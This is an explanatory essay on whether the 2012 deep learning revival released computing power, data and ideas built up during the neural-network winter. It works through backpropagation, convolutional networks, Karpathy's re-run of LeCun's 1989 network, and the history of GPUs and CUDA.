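# The deep learning revival as the release of inputs built up during the AI winter

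## What the claim says and which AI winter it concerns

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a computer program learns a task from examples using a neural network with many layers. Most systems now sold as AI depend on it. Researchers first experimented with neural networks in the 1950s. The networks attracted a surge of interest in the late 1980s and early 1990s, then fell out of favour until about 2012, when AlexNet, a network built at the University of Toronto, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Within a few years, neural networks had become the dominant method in much of the field.

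One popular explanation for the deep learning revival is that the inputs it needed had built up during the AI winter. Fei-Fei Li, whose team assembled the images AlexNet was trained on, said that in 2012 "three fundamental elements of modern AI converged for the first time". She meant neural networks, large datasets and graphics chips, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

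This explanation has a weak and a strong version. The weak claim is that the inputs of the 2012 breakthrough existed before it. An input is anything AI progress draws on: computing power, data, ideas, trained people, money. The strong claim is that a stall stores up progress, which is then released at a faster rate than before the stall. A stall is a period in which results from an approach improve little, whatever the cause.

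The weak claim concerns dates, and something similar would be true of almost any invention, since inventors work with parts that already exist. The strong claim concerns speed, and it needs much better evidence because it implies that a long quiet period in a technology is a reason to expect a sharp jump later.

### Neural networks and what feeds them

A neural network consists of many small mathematical functions, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron computes a weighted average of the numbers it receives and passes on a result based on that average. A network for reading handwritten digits takes in the brightness of each pixel and produces ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The probabilities it produces for a given image depend on its weights (also called parameters), which set how much each number counts in each neuron's average.

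Training is the search for good weights. The programmer starts with random weights and runs the network on many examples with known answers. After each example or small batch, the training program strengthens the connections that pushed the output toward the right answer and weakens those that pushed it away. In a network with many layers, it is hard to tell which way to adjust a weight in the middle, because changing it affects all the layers after it. Backpropagation solves this by working backwards from the output, layer by layer, to compute how each weight should change. A convolutional network, a design suited to images, applies the same small filters across the whole picture, so a filter that detects an edge in one corner detects it everywhere.

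Ideas here are training methods and network designs like these two. Data are the training examples. A large network trained on too few examples fits their peculiarities and does badly on anything new. Compute, short for computing power, limits how large a network researchers can train, and on how many examples, with the time and money they have.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training one model. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers, and a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second (FLOP/s). For large totals researchers often use the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second kept up for a day:

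10^15 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

A chip that sustains 10^12 FLOP/s would take 1,000 days to do that much work. A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip built to draw video-game images. It does many simple calculations in parallel, as neural-network training requires.

The usual measure of error for images in this period was top-5 error, the share of images for which the right label is not among a system's five guesses. For speech it was word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. A transcript that gets one word wrong and drops another from a ten-word sentence has a word error rate of 20 percent.

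### The funding winters and the neural-network winter

An AI winter is a period of low funding and interest in AI. The usual dating puts one in the mid-1970s and another in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The later one followed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules written down by human specialists. According to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, sales then slumped, investors stopped funding startups, and university researchers found grants harder to get. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak to a low around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. By that measure, the winter lasted much longer than in the usual dating.

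Neural networks went in and out of favour at different times from expert systems. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with a single layer of weights could recognise only a limited range of patterns, and by the 1980s the subject had vanished from AI textbooks. Interest returned while expert systems were collapsing. Neural networks looked new and exciting to computer scientists of the mid-1990s, according to Communications of the ACM, and a widely used 1995 textbook gave them one of its 27 chapters. But attempts to apply them to larger and more complex images went badly, and interest faded again. A student who took Princeton's AI course in the autumn of 2008 later wrote in Understanding AI that he had come away with the impression that neural networks "had become a backwater".

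The claim concerns the neural-network winter, the period from the mid-1990s to about 2012 when most machine-learning researchers preferred other methods. The investment boom in machine learning came after the successes of 2012, so calling this period simply "the AI winter" is misleading. That name can suggest that funding dried up and that its return revived neural networks.

Machine learning as a whole also continued. Many researchers moved to support vector machines, which separate two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Such systems won the 2010 and 2011 rounds of the contest that AlexNet won in 2012. Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks, which tie beliefs to observations through probabilities, gave AI a statistical basis from the late 1980s. At IBM, Fred Jelinek's group had been working on speech recognition since the 1970s, training its models on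 large collections of text while others wrote grammar rules. One source was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust actions. Statistical methods were mainstream in language processing by about 1992, and by the end of the decade ordinary home computers could transcribe continuous speech.

These advances complicate the strong claim, because rival methods were using the faster computers and bigger collections of text. Any stock that built up was one that neural networks alone left unused, and its size probably differed between fields. The "earlier trend" that neural networks had to beat after 2012 was the steady improvement of support vector machines and statistical models, which was slow in some places.

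### Where the word "overhang" comes from

Before 2012, writers on the future of AI already called an idle stock of this kind an "overhang". An early use is in Yudkowsky (2008), *Hard Takeoff*, part of a debate with the economist Robin Hanson that LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* dates to late 2008. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, argued that hardware was so far ahead of AI theory that "we have incredibly fast computers we don't know how to use for thinking", and that getting the theory right could therefore produce a sudden jolt. He did not formally define "hardware overhang", and the term may be older. He also extended the idea to experimental data that people have gathered but don't use efficiently.

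Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg built an argument about timing on the same idea. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, starts from a common forecast that cheap hardware will match the human brain within a few decades and the software will follow within about two more, so human-level AI will arrive before 2060. Sandberg (2010), *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of their conference talk, argues that if hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will run at the limit of what its builders can afford, leaving little computing power for more copies. If software is the bottleneck, hardware will keep improving past the necessary level while researchers search for the right ideas. When they find them, a "hardware overhang" will let them run many copies, or much faster ones, immediately. The summary concludes that the transition would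 be gradual if human-level AI arrived early and sharp if it arrived late.

Writing two years before AlexNet, Sandberg leaned toward software as the real constraint. He noted that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. In his scenario the hardware is available before the ideas, whereas in Li's account of 2012 the central idea was decades old and the chips and data came late. Both are overhangs, but a different input arrived last in each, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

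Later definitions mostly covered only hardware. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) used "computing overhang" for the "tremendous amounts of cheap computing power" that could be available if algorithms for general intelligence took very long to find while chips kept improving. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) describes a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* adds that the hardware was serving other purposes before it became available for AI, which fits the history of GPUs well.

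Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treated both hardware and existing human writings as resources that a new AI might absorb quickly. A comment under *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, raises what seems to be the main difficulty with all such arguments. If hardware is cheap and helpful, developers will already have been buying it on the way to human-level AI, so it is unclear why any would be left unused.

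All these definitions concern running a future AI. The claim about 2012 concerns training far more modest systems, so "overhang" must have a broader meaning here. It is an existing amount of an input that people could use for AI but do not yet use.

### How one missing input can hide the growth of the others

Suppose that results depend entirely on whichever of three inputs is scarcest, compute, data or ideas. Economists assume the same of goods that are useful only in fixed proportions, such as left and right shoes. The units are chosen so that one unit of each input supports one unit of results. Ideas are plentiful from the start, at 100 units. Compute doubles every two years. Data stay at 1 unit until somebody builds a large dataset shortly before year 10, after which data keep pace with compute.

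| Year | Ideas | Compute | Data | Results (the lowest of the three) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 100 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 100 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 100 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 100 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 12 | 100 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

Results show no improvement for eight years because data are the binding input, the one whose shortage limits results. In year 8, fifteen of the sixteen units of compute are unused overhang. Results then rise 32-fold in two years. Ordinary growth in compute over those two years accounts for a factor of 2, and the four missed doublings, which come all at once, account for the remaining factor of 16. By year 12, results are back to doubling every two years.

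An observer in year 8 could reasonably call the approach a failure, since more compute had not improved results. A reader commenting on the Understanding AI article argues similarly that the conventional wisdom in the real case was right, because the separate components did not work until someone combined them. The observer also could not have known that the dataset was coming. If the missing input had been an idea that nobody ever found, results would have stayed flat indefinitely, so a stall alone is not enough to predict whether progress will resume.

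The assumption of fixed proportions is extreme. If extra compute can partly make up for missing data, results still grow somewhat during the stall, and the jump is smaller. For instance, if results equal the square root of compute times data, they reach 4 by year 8 and then rise eightfold to 32. Forecasters still debate how far one input can substitute for another. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), one of the strongest objections to runaway progress in AI software is that a shortage of compute for experiments would hold it back.

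AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, which deals with deliberate pauses in AI development, contrasts two simple models of whether a field catches up after a pause. In one, developers jump to where they would have been without the pause. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so the pause delays results by exactly its own length. In the example above, results would then be 2 in year 10 and 4 in year 12. On this account, the truth lies somewhere in between, partly because people learn by doing. A team does better on a very large training run if it did one a tenth of the size a year earlier.

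According to the same article, great historical analogues probably don't exist. A great one would be a technology whose equivalent of training compute grew until something outside the field stopped that growth. The neural-network winter doesn't meet that standard, since researchers turned away from neural networks largely because of disappointing results.

### Three tests

Three questions help to tell, for any particular input, whether the history supports more than the weak claim.

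**Did the input grow for reasons outside AI?** If AI researchers are the main buyers of an input, a slump in AI slows its growth, and little accumulates. An input that people outside AI pay for can keep growing through the slump.

An overhang consists of inputs that were usable but unused. A chip that only games programmers know how to program, or a collection of unlabeled photographs, is closer to raw material than to an overhang. The dates that matter are when a competent research group could first have used the input at reasonable cost and when one first did. If the gap is only a year or two, researchers were waiting for the input and took it up promptly, which would support the weak claim and count against the strong one.

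Progress afterwards that was faster than the old trend does not by itself show that researchers were using up the stock, since new money and new people can also speed up a field. But a stock runs out. In the example, it provided a factor of 16, and after that results could grow only as fast as the inputs. If rapid progress continues well beyond what the idle stock could have supplied, something else must be sustaining it.

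## Backpropagation and convolutional networks: ideas that waited

The ideas behind AlexNet were older than its other inputs. Its training method, backpropagation, was in print by 1970 and widely known by 1986, and its design, the convolutional network, had nearly its modern form by 1989. If those ideas were enough to end the neural-network winter, a shortage of something else delayed the revival, but if new techniques were also needed, part of the delay was the time it took to find them.

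### Backpropagation in numbers

Consider a network with two inputs, a middle or "hidden" layer of two neurons, A and B, and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds up the results and passes the sum z through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The output is a weighted sum of what A and B pass on. In this training example the inputs are 1 and 2, and the right answer is 1. The network first runs forward:

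A: (0.4 × 1) + (−0.2 × 2) = 0, which the sigmoid turns into 0.5

B: (−0.6 × 1) + (0.3 × 2) = 0, which the sigmoid turns into 0.5

Output: (0.8 × 0.5) + (−0.4 × 0.5) = 0.2

The output is 0.8 too low. Half the square of that gap, a common measure of error, is 0.32. For each of the six weights, backpropagation computes a gradient, the rate at which the error would rise if that weight rose slightly. It starts with the gradient for the output, which is the output minus the right answer, or −0.8. The minus sign means that a higher output would reduce the error.

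The gradient of a weight leading to the output is −0.8 times the number that weight multiplies. That number is 0.5 for both weights, so both gradients are −0.4. To go back a layer, the program multiplies −0.8 by the weight linking each hidden neuron to the output, which gives −0.64 for A and 0.32 for B, so A's signal should be stronger and B's weaker. It then multiplies each result by the slope of the sigmoid, which is 0.25 at this point, to get −0.16 and 0.08. Multiplying these by the two inputs gives the gradients of the remaining four weights. Finally, the program subtracts a fraction of each gradient, here half, from the corresponding weight.

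| Weight | Before | Gradient | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to output | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| B to output | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| First input to A | 0.4 | −0.16 | 0.48 |
| Second input to A | −0.2 | −0.32 | −0.04 |
| First input to B | −0.6 | 0.08 | −0.64 |
| Second input to B | 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

With the new weights the output is 0.51, and the error falls from 0.32 to 0.12. In a deeper network, the program repeats the same two multiplications, by weight and by slope, at every layer on the way back.

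The advantage of backpropagation is that it takes little computation. A programmer could find the same gradients by nudging one weight at a time and rerunning the network, but a network with 60,000 weights would need 60,000 reruns per example. Backpropagation finds all the gradients in one backward pass. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2014), a historical survey of the field, reports that this pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass.

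### Who invented it

Much of backpropagation came from outside AI. Jürgen Schmidhuber traces it to control theory in the early 1960s, where Kelley, Bryson and others used it to optimise systems with several stages. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa's master's thesis described an efficient version for arbitrary networks of calculations, without mentioning neural networks. Paul Werbos discussed applying the method to neural networks in 1974 and described an application in 1981. Parker and Yann LeCun each published related work in 1985.

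Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published the version of backpropagation that caught on in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986). They stressed that a network trained this way can create useful new features in its hidden layers, which earlier methods could not do. Their short reference list includes LeCun's 1985 paper but neither Linnainmaa nor Werbos.

Researchers still dispute who invented backpropagation. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates the invention to 1963 and lists reinventions in 1976 and 1988, apparently using the dates of later publications of Linnainmaa's and Rumelhart's work. Schmidhuber, who has a stake in the dispute, claims in *Deep Learning* (2019) that his own group in Munich published many of the ideas behind the deep learning revolution within twelve months in 1990 and 1991. But the accounts agree that neural-network researchers had the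 method by 1986, twenty-six years before AlexNet.

There was also a sixteen-year delay between Linnainmaa's thesis and the 1986 paper, and slow chips probably don't explain all of it. An idea can go unused because the people who need it don't read the field where it appeared.

### Convolution and shared weights

In an ordinary layer, every neuron has a separate weight for every pixel, so the network has to learn to detect an edge separately at each position. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, using the same few weights at every position.

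Suppose a row of pixels has the values 0 0 0 1 1 1, dark on the left and light on the right. A filter with the weights −1 and +1 subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour and produces 0 0 1 0 0, where the 1 marks the edge. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, the same two weights still detect it, and the output becomes 0 1 0 0 0.

Reusing small filters across an image greatly reduces the number of weights a network has to learn. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes LeNet-5, which reads handwritten characters from images of 32 × 32 pixels. The network's first layer slides six filters of 5 × 5 pixels over the image. Each filter has 25 weights and one added constant, so the layer has only 156 numbers to learn, although it makes 122,304 connections. Giving each of the layer's 4,704 neurons a separate weight for every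 pixel would require about 4.8 million weights.

The next layer averages blocks of 2 × 2 values, which makes the exact position of a feature matter less. LeNet-5 has 345,308 connections but only about 60,000 trainable weights, including the constants. Because it has so few weights, it can learn from fewer training examples. The only change to backpropagation is that, after computing a gradient for every connection, the program adds up the gradients of all the connections that share a weight.

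This design came from research on vision. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to edges at particular angles. In 1979 Kunihiko Fukushima built the Neocognitron, an artificial network with a similar structure. It already had sliding filters and layers that reduce resolution, and Schmidhuber considers it very similar to the contest-winning networks of the 2010s. But Fukushima set its weights by hand or with local rules that used no labels.

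LeCun's group at Bell Labs combined the design with backpropagation ten years later. In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) trained a single network to map the image of a digit to its class. A second 1989 paper, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, reports a 1 percent error rate on US Postal Service digits, with about 9 percent rejected as too uncertain.

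### What the networks of the 1990s could do

These networks had commercial uses. A bank that LeCun's group worked with considered an automatic cheque reader worth buying if it read half the cheques with less than 1 percent error and left the rest to human operators. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, the group's system read 82 percent correctly, got 1 percent wrong and rejected 17 percent. Its predecessor had read 68 percent correctly. US banks used the system from June 1996, and it was soon reading millions of cheques a day. At one point it read more than 10 percent of all cheques deposited in the United States, according to a book by Cade Metz quoted in Understanding AI.

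On single digits, convolutional networks had only a small lead over other methods. LeNet-5 misread 0.95 percent of 10,000 test digits, or 0.8 percent when the researchers added randomly distorted copies of the training images. One version of the support vector machine also reached 0.8 percent, although it had no built-in knowledge of images and would have done just as well if the pixels of every image had been scrambled in the same way. That version needed far more computation than LeNet-5, but a slimmed-down one with 1.1 percent error needed only about 60 percent more. Preferring support vector machines in 1998 was consistent with these results.

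LeCun and colleagues predicted that the advantage of neural networks would become "more striking" as training databases grew. They credited the previous decade's progress to large databases, powerful learning techniques and cheap machines with fast arithmetic. These are almost the same as Li's three elements of 2012. The three had therefore come together once before, on a much smaller scale, in a market where the images were tiny and labelled examples were available.

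### Why larger networks did not follow

Computing power was the first limit on the size of networks. LeNet-5 took two to three days to train on one 200 MHz processor in a Silicon Graphics server. In 1989 it would have taken several weeks and more data than existed, so LeCun's group did not consider a network that complex. AlexNet had about 60 million weights, a thousand times as many as LeNet-5. If training time had grown only in proportion to the number of weights, training AlexNet on LeNet-5's processor would have taken five to eight years, and AlexNet also trained on many more and larger images. The second limit was the lack of such images. No comparable labelled collection existed, and producing one in the 1990s would have been hugely expensive.

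Adding layers caused a third problem, known as vanishing gradients. In the worked example, the sigmoid cut A's gradient from −0.64 to −0.16, a factor of 0.25, which is the steepest slope a sigmoid has. Ten sigmoid layers would shrink a gradient to at most about a millionth of its size unless large weights compensated, so the earliest layers would hardly learn. Weights that large can make the gradients explode instead.

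By the late 1980s, researchers had noticed that extra hidden layers often brought no benefit, and by 1991 they understood why, according to Schmidhuber. Many took comfort in a theorem that a single hidden layer with enough neurons can approximate any continuous function. LeCun's group avoided some of the trouble by choosing LeNet-5's squashing function and initial weights to keep signals in a similar range from layer to layer.

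### The hardware lottery

Hooker, then a researcher at Google, attributes most of the delay to hardware. She defines a "hardware lottery" as a case where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Her main example, in a section titled "The Lost Decades", is deep neural networks. She argues that most of the algorithms had existed for decades, but the standard processors of the time were badly suited to them. A central processing unit (CPU) handles varied instructions well, but it receives data from memory through a single channel with limited capacity. Training a network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which quickly uses up that capacity.

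Some researchers saw the need for parallel machines in the early 1980s, and several groups built them. Most of the machines that reached real use were designed for logic programming, the dominant approach to AI at the time. The few chips made for neural networks had no consumer market to pay for repeated redesigns. The available software also suited logic better. AI students learned LISP and Prolog, which were awkward for writing neural networks, and good tools for neural networks became common only in the 2000s.

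Evidence from the period supports much of this. LeCun and colleagues report that special chips ran an earlier version of LeNet-5 at more than 1,000 characters per second, but that ordinary computers were improving so fast that they soon made such chips obsolete. Peter Norvig, later a co-author of a standard AI textbook, remembers building a neural network as a student after hearing Geoffrey Hinton speak in about 1981. It ran for two days on its first real problem without reaching an answer, and his group returned to knowledge-based systems. In an interview quoted in *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*, he guesses that a modern computer would have needed about five seconds. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, called the history of neural nets "inextricable from hardware".

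Hooker overstates the case in places. She writes that training networks with multiple layers on CPUs "simply wasn't possible", but LeNet-5 had seven layers and trained on a CPU in days. Her account of the lost decades also focuses on chips and software, while LeCun's group named a lack of data as a separate limit. And if the old algorithms were missing something important, better chips alone would not have been enough to make them work.

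### Techniques added after 1998

Accounts of the revival usually include four additions. The earliest was layer-wise pretraining, which Hinton's group and others developed in 2006. This method trains one layer at a time, without labels, to capture patterns in the output of the layer below. Backpropagation then adjusts the whole network, starting from weights that are already useful. Schmidhuber points to similar schemes from 1987 and 1991.

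In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio proposed a better way to choose a network's random starting weights (its initialisation). They set the range of the weights from the number of connections on both sides of a layer, to keep the signals going forward and the gradients going back from shrinking or growing much. LeNet-5 already used a simpler rule, which divided the range by the number of incoming connections.

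Rectified linear units spread through deep networks in 2010 and 2011. They replace the sigmoid with a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope is 1 for any positive input, so an active neuron passes its gradient back without shrinking it as a sigmoid does.

Hinton's group also introduced dropout in 2012. It switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step, so the network cannot depend on a few of them working together. This helps most when a network has many weights and too few examples, so it partly makes up for scarce data.

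It is unclear how much the revival depended on these techniques. Schmidhuber reports that most of the neural networks that won contests up to 2014 used no unsupervised training, so pretraining turned out to be dispensable. He also lists a 2010 result in which plain backpropagation, run on a GPU with distorted training images, set a new record on the handwritten digits that LeNet-5 had been tested on. Both the training method and the distortions were available in 1998, so this case supports Hooker. But the digits are small images, and the techniques may have mattered more for large photographs.

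### Karpathy's re-run of the 1989 network

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 zip-code network and tried to improve it with modern methods. The network had about 1,000 neurons and 9,760 weights, and trained on 7,291 images of 16 × 16 pixels. The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from the later collection used for LeNet-5. He also had to guess a few details that the 1989 paper left out.

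The original network trained for three days on a Sun workstation. Karpathy's version made the same 23 passes over the data in about 90 seconds on a laptop, roughly 3,000 times faster. It got 82 of 2,007 test digits wrong, compared with 102 in the original, so the reconstruction is close but not exact. He then added modern techniques one at a time, keeping the earlier ones.

| Change | Test digits wrong |
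|---|---|
| 1989 method, rebuilt | 82 |
| Measure of error designed for choosing among classes | 87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight | 72 |
| Training images shifted by up to one pixel | 43 |
| Dropout and rectified linear units | 32 |

Together these changes cut the errors by about 60 percent without enlarging the network or collecting new images. They also made training take almost four times as long, which in 1989 would have been nearly twelve days. With the old method, about seven times as many training images reduced the errors from 82 to 54. Combining the extra images with the modern techniques reduced them to 24.

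The largest single gain came from shifting the images, which accounts for 29 of the 50 errors removed. By 1998, LeCun's group was already using shifts and other distortions, and it had its own method for adapting the step size for each weight. Dropout, which was new in 2012, came with 11 fewer errors, and Karpathy found that rectified linear units did little by themselves. These shares are rough, because the order of the changes affects them and differences of a few errors could be chance.

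After these steps Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. He concluded that someone sent back to 1989 with modern knowledge would eventually need a bigger computer to make further progress. That is good evidence for Hooker's view, but the experiment is biased toward it, because rectified linear units and dropout matter most in large networks, and a network with fewer than 10,000 weights benefits little from them.

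Most of the methods AlexNet used in 2012 were known by 1998. LeCun's paper that year included backpropagation, convolution with shared weights, layers that reduce resolution, and distorted training images. The main additions, rectified linear units and dropout, take only a few lines of code, though it is hard to know how well AlexNet would have done without them.

Slow computers may also explain why nobody had found those additions sooner. A hundred experiments take two and a half hours at 90 seconds a run, but ten months at three days a run. If scarce compute held back the search for ideas, then compute and ideas were not separate inputs, and researchers with faster machines would have found more ideas by 1998.

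## Graphics chips paid for by video games

The faster machines came from the video-game industry. AlexNet was trained on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, which Nvidia sold mainly to gamers. Whether such cards were an overhang depends on when researchers could first train neural networks on them and how much faster the cards were than ordinary processors.

### Pixels and neurons

A game scene is made of triangles. To draw one, the graphics card runs the same short program for every pixel the triangle covers. The program works out the pixel's colour by multiplying and adding numbers for light and surface texture. No pixel's colour depends on its neighbours', so the card can compute many at once.

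A layer of a neural network has the same structure, because no neuron's output depends on the others in its layer. When a network processes several examples together, the calculation is a matrix multiplication, which combines each row of one table of numbers with each column of another. The table below shows this calculation for neurons A and B from the backpropagation example, with their original weights and three training examples.

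| | Example 1 (inputs 1 and 2) | Example 2 (inputs 2 and 1) | Example 3 (inputs 0 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (weights 0.4 and −0.2) | 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 |
| B (weights −0.6 and 0.3) | −0.6 + 0.6 = 0 | −1.2 + 0.3 = −0.9 | 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 |

The six results take twelve multiplications and six additions, and six small processors could each compute one result without waiting for the others. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 × 1,000 numbers gives a million results, each the sum of 1,000 products, so it takes about two billion operations.

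A CPU is slow at this because it has only a few cores, each of which runs its instructions largely one after another. Much of the chip consists of caches, which keep recent data near the cores, and circuits that control the order of the work. These help with varied programs but add little when the same simple step repeats a billion times. A GPU uses more of its transistors for arithmetic. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) compared a dual-core CPU with an Nvidia GTX 280, which had 240 simple cores. Such cards also have memory that delivers data several times faster than a CPU's, and they switch to calculations that are ready while others wait for data.

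The connection between the card and the rest of the computer is the bottleneck. On their system, multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 tables took about 20 milliseconds, most of it taken up by moving the numbers to the card and back. Keeping the weights on the card throughout training and sending the examples in large batches reduces this delay. This works well for neural networks because they reuse the same weights for every example.

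### Who paid for the chips

*Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, 2005) gives the price of a high-end graphics card in the mid-2000s as $200 to $500. That price was possible only because so many people bought the cards. According to Hooker, developing a new chip in recent years has cost $30 million to $80 million and taken two to three years. Neural-network researchers could not have paid for that. In 2009 Hinton told about a thousand machine-learning researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia cards, then asked the company for a free one and was refused, according to Understanding AI. If everyone in the audience had bought a $400 card, Nvidia would have taken in about $400,000, roughly 1 percent of the cost of developing one chip.

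Hardware built for AI had no market like video games to support it. Lisp machines, workstations designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of the expert-systems boom, lost their customers in the late 1980s as cheaper general-purpose computers caught up with them. The Connection Machine, a parallel computer from 1985, depended on money from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and its maker went bankrupt after that funding ran out. Neural network chips that followed in the 1990s, including an analogue one in 1991, were also short-lived.

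All of these machines competed with ordinary processors, which Hooker says became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010. Steinkraus and colleagues wrote that using dedicated hardware for machine learning "typically ends up in disaster" because it was expensive, unreliable, poorly documented and obsolete within a few years. One of the three researchers had seen several such projects fail. Graphics cards avoided this outcome because gamers paid for each new generation, and programs written for the old cards ran faster on the new ones. The latest upgrade had doubled the speed of the team's program.

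GPUs therefore pass the first test for an overhang, since the chips kept improving whatever happened to interest in AI.

### Training by drawing pictures, 2004 to 2006

Until 2007, the only way to program a GPU was to express the problem as a drawing. In *GPU implementation of neural networks*, Oh and Jung (2004) stored the weights as one image and the inputs as another, then told the card to draw a rectangle covering the whole screen. To colour the pixel in row 3 and column 5, for example, the card multiplied row 3 of the weights by column 5 of the inputs and added up the products. The finished image was the result of the matrix multiplication.

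Their program ran about 20 times faster on an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro GPU than on a CPU. It ran a network that detected text in images but did not train it. The GPU spent nearly nine-tenths of its time preparing the images.

Training was harder. Steinkraus and colleagues needed about twenty different drawing programs to train a two-layer network on handwritten digits. An ATI card ran the training up to seven times faster than their basic CPU program, but it stored numbers in only 24 bits. Training makes many tiny changes to the weights, and at that precision too many of them were lost to rounding, so the trained network made about twice as many errors. An Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra, which used 32 bits, was as accurate as the CPU and up to 3.3 times faster.

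Even that gain came mostly from comparing the GPU with a basic CPU program. Intel sold a library of optimised routines that made training 2.2 times faster on the same CPU, which reduced the GPU's advantage to about 1.5 times. In 2006 *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, by Chellapilla, Puri and Simard, reported a similarly small advantage for convolutional networks. Rearranging each convolution as a matrix multiplication made training 2.4 to 3 times faster on a CPU with optimised routines. A GPU made it 3.1 to 4.1 times faster, which was only about a third better than the optimised CPU version.

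Based on these figures, there was hardly any overhang in graphics chips by 2006. A team that put great effort into using a GPU gained less than it would have by waiting a year or two for a better one.

The 2005 work contains an early sign that GPUs would suit neural networks better than rival methods. Steinkraus and colleagues ruled out several other methods, including support vector machines, because these needed to fetch too much data from memory. The advantage was not absolute, since another group had support vector machines running on GPUs by 2008.

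### CUDA and its doubters

Nvidia announced CUDA in 2006 and released the first version in 2007. It is a programming system, close to the widely used language C, for writing short programs that run on each of a GPU's small cores. Programmers no longer had to describe their calculations as triangles and textures.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, hoped to sell GPUs to scientists for work such as weather simulation and oil exploration. Investors doubted that such a market existed. The podcaster Ben Gilbert said in a New Yorker article quoted by Understanding AI that Nvidia was spending "many billions" on "an obscure corner of academic and scientific computing". By the end of 2008 Nvidia's share price had fallen 70 percent, although much of that fall coincided with the financial crisis. Downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years.

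Hooker calls the arrival of GPUs in AI a "hardware fluke", which is a fair description of the chips, since Nvidia had designed them for games. But CUDA was a deliberate and costly attempt to make them useful for other kinds of computing, and without it the gains would have stayed close to those of 2006. Nvidia also had some knowledge of neural networks, because Ian Buck, one of the three people behind the 2005 experiments, had already moved there from Stanford when the experiments were published.

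### Speed-ups of 2009 to 2011

Once CUDA was available, reported speedups rose from about 3 times to between 10 and 150 times. Raina and colleagues trained deep belief networks, which use layer-wise pretraining. In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA*, Krizhevsky (2009) trained a small convolutional network three and a half years before AlexNet, which he also programmed. In *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, Scherer and Behnke (2009) adapted CUDA to similar networks, aiming to handle large photographs.

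Two more results came from IDSIA, a research institute in Lugano, Switzerland, where Dan Cireşan worked in Jürgen Schmidhuber's group. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues used ordinary networks without convolution in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), and convolutional networks in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (2011).

| Work | What ran on the GPU | Speed-up over a CPU |
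|---|---|---|
| Raina and colleagues, 2009 | Deep belief networks with 0.6 to 45 million weights | 13 to 73 times |
| Krizhevsky, 2009 | The convolutions in a small network | 125 to 150 times |
| Scherer and Behnke, 2009 | Convolutional networks | About 100 times |
| Cireşan and colleagues, 2010 | Ordinary networks with up to 12 million weights | 40 times |
| Cireşan and colleagues, 2011 | Convolutional networks | 10 to 60 times |

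The largest speedup figures probably overstate the GPU's advantage. Krizhevsky's GPU completed one convolution of about 3.2 billion operations in 13 milliseconds, or 2.4 × 10^11 FLOP/s. The CPU was 125 times slower, at about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s. Its two cores ran at 2.4 billion cycles per second, and cores of that kind could each handle four numbers per cycle, which gives a theoretical speed of at least 19 × 10^9 FLOP/s. The CPU program used about a tenth of that, and a better program would have narrowed the gap.

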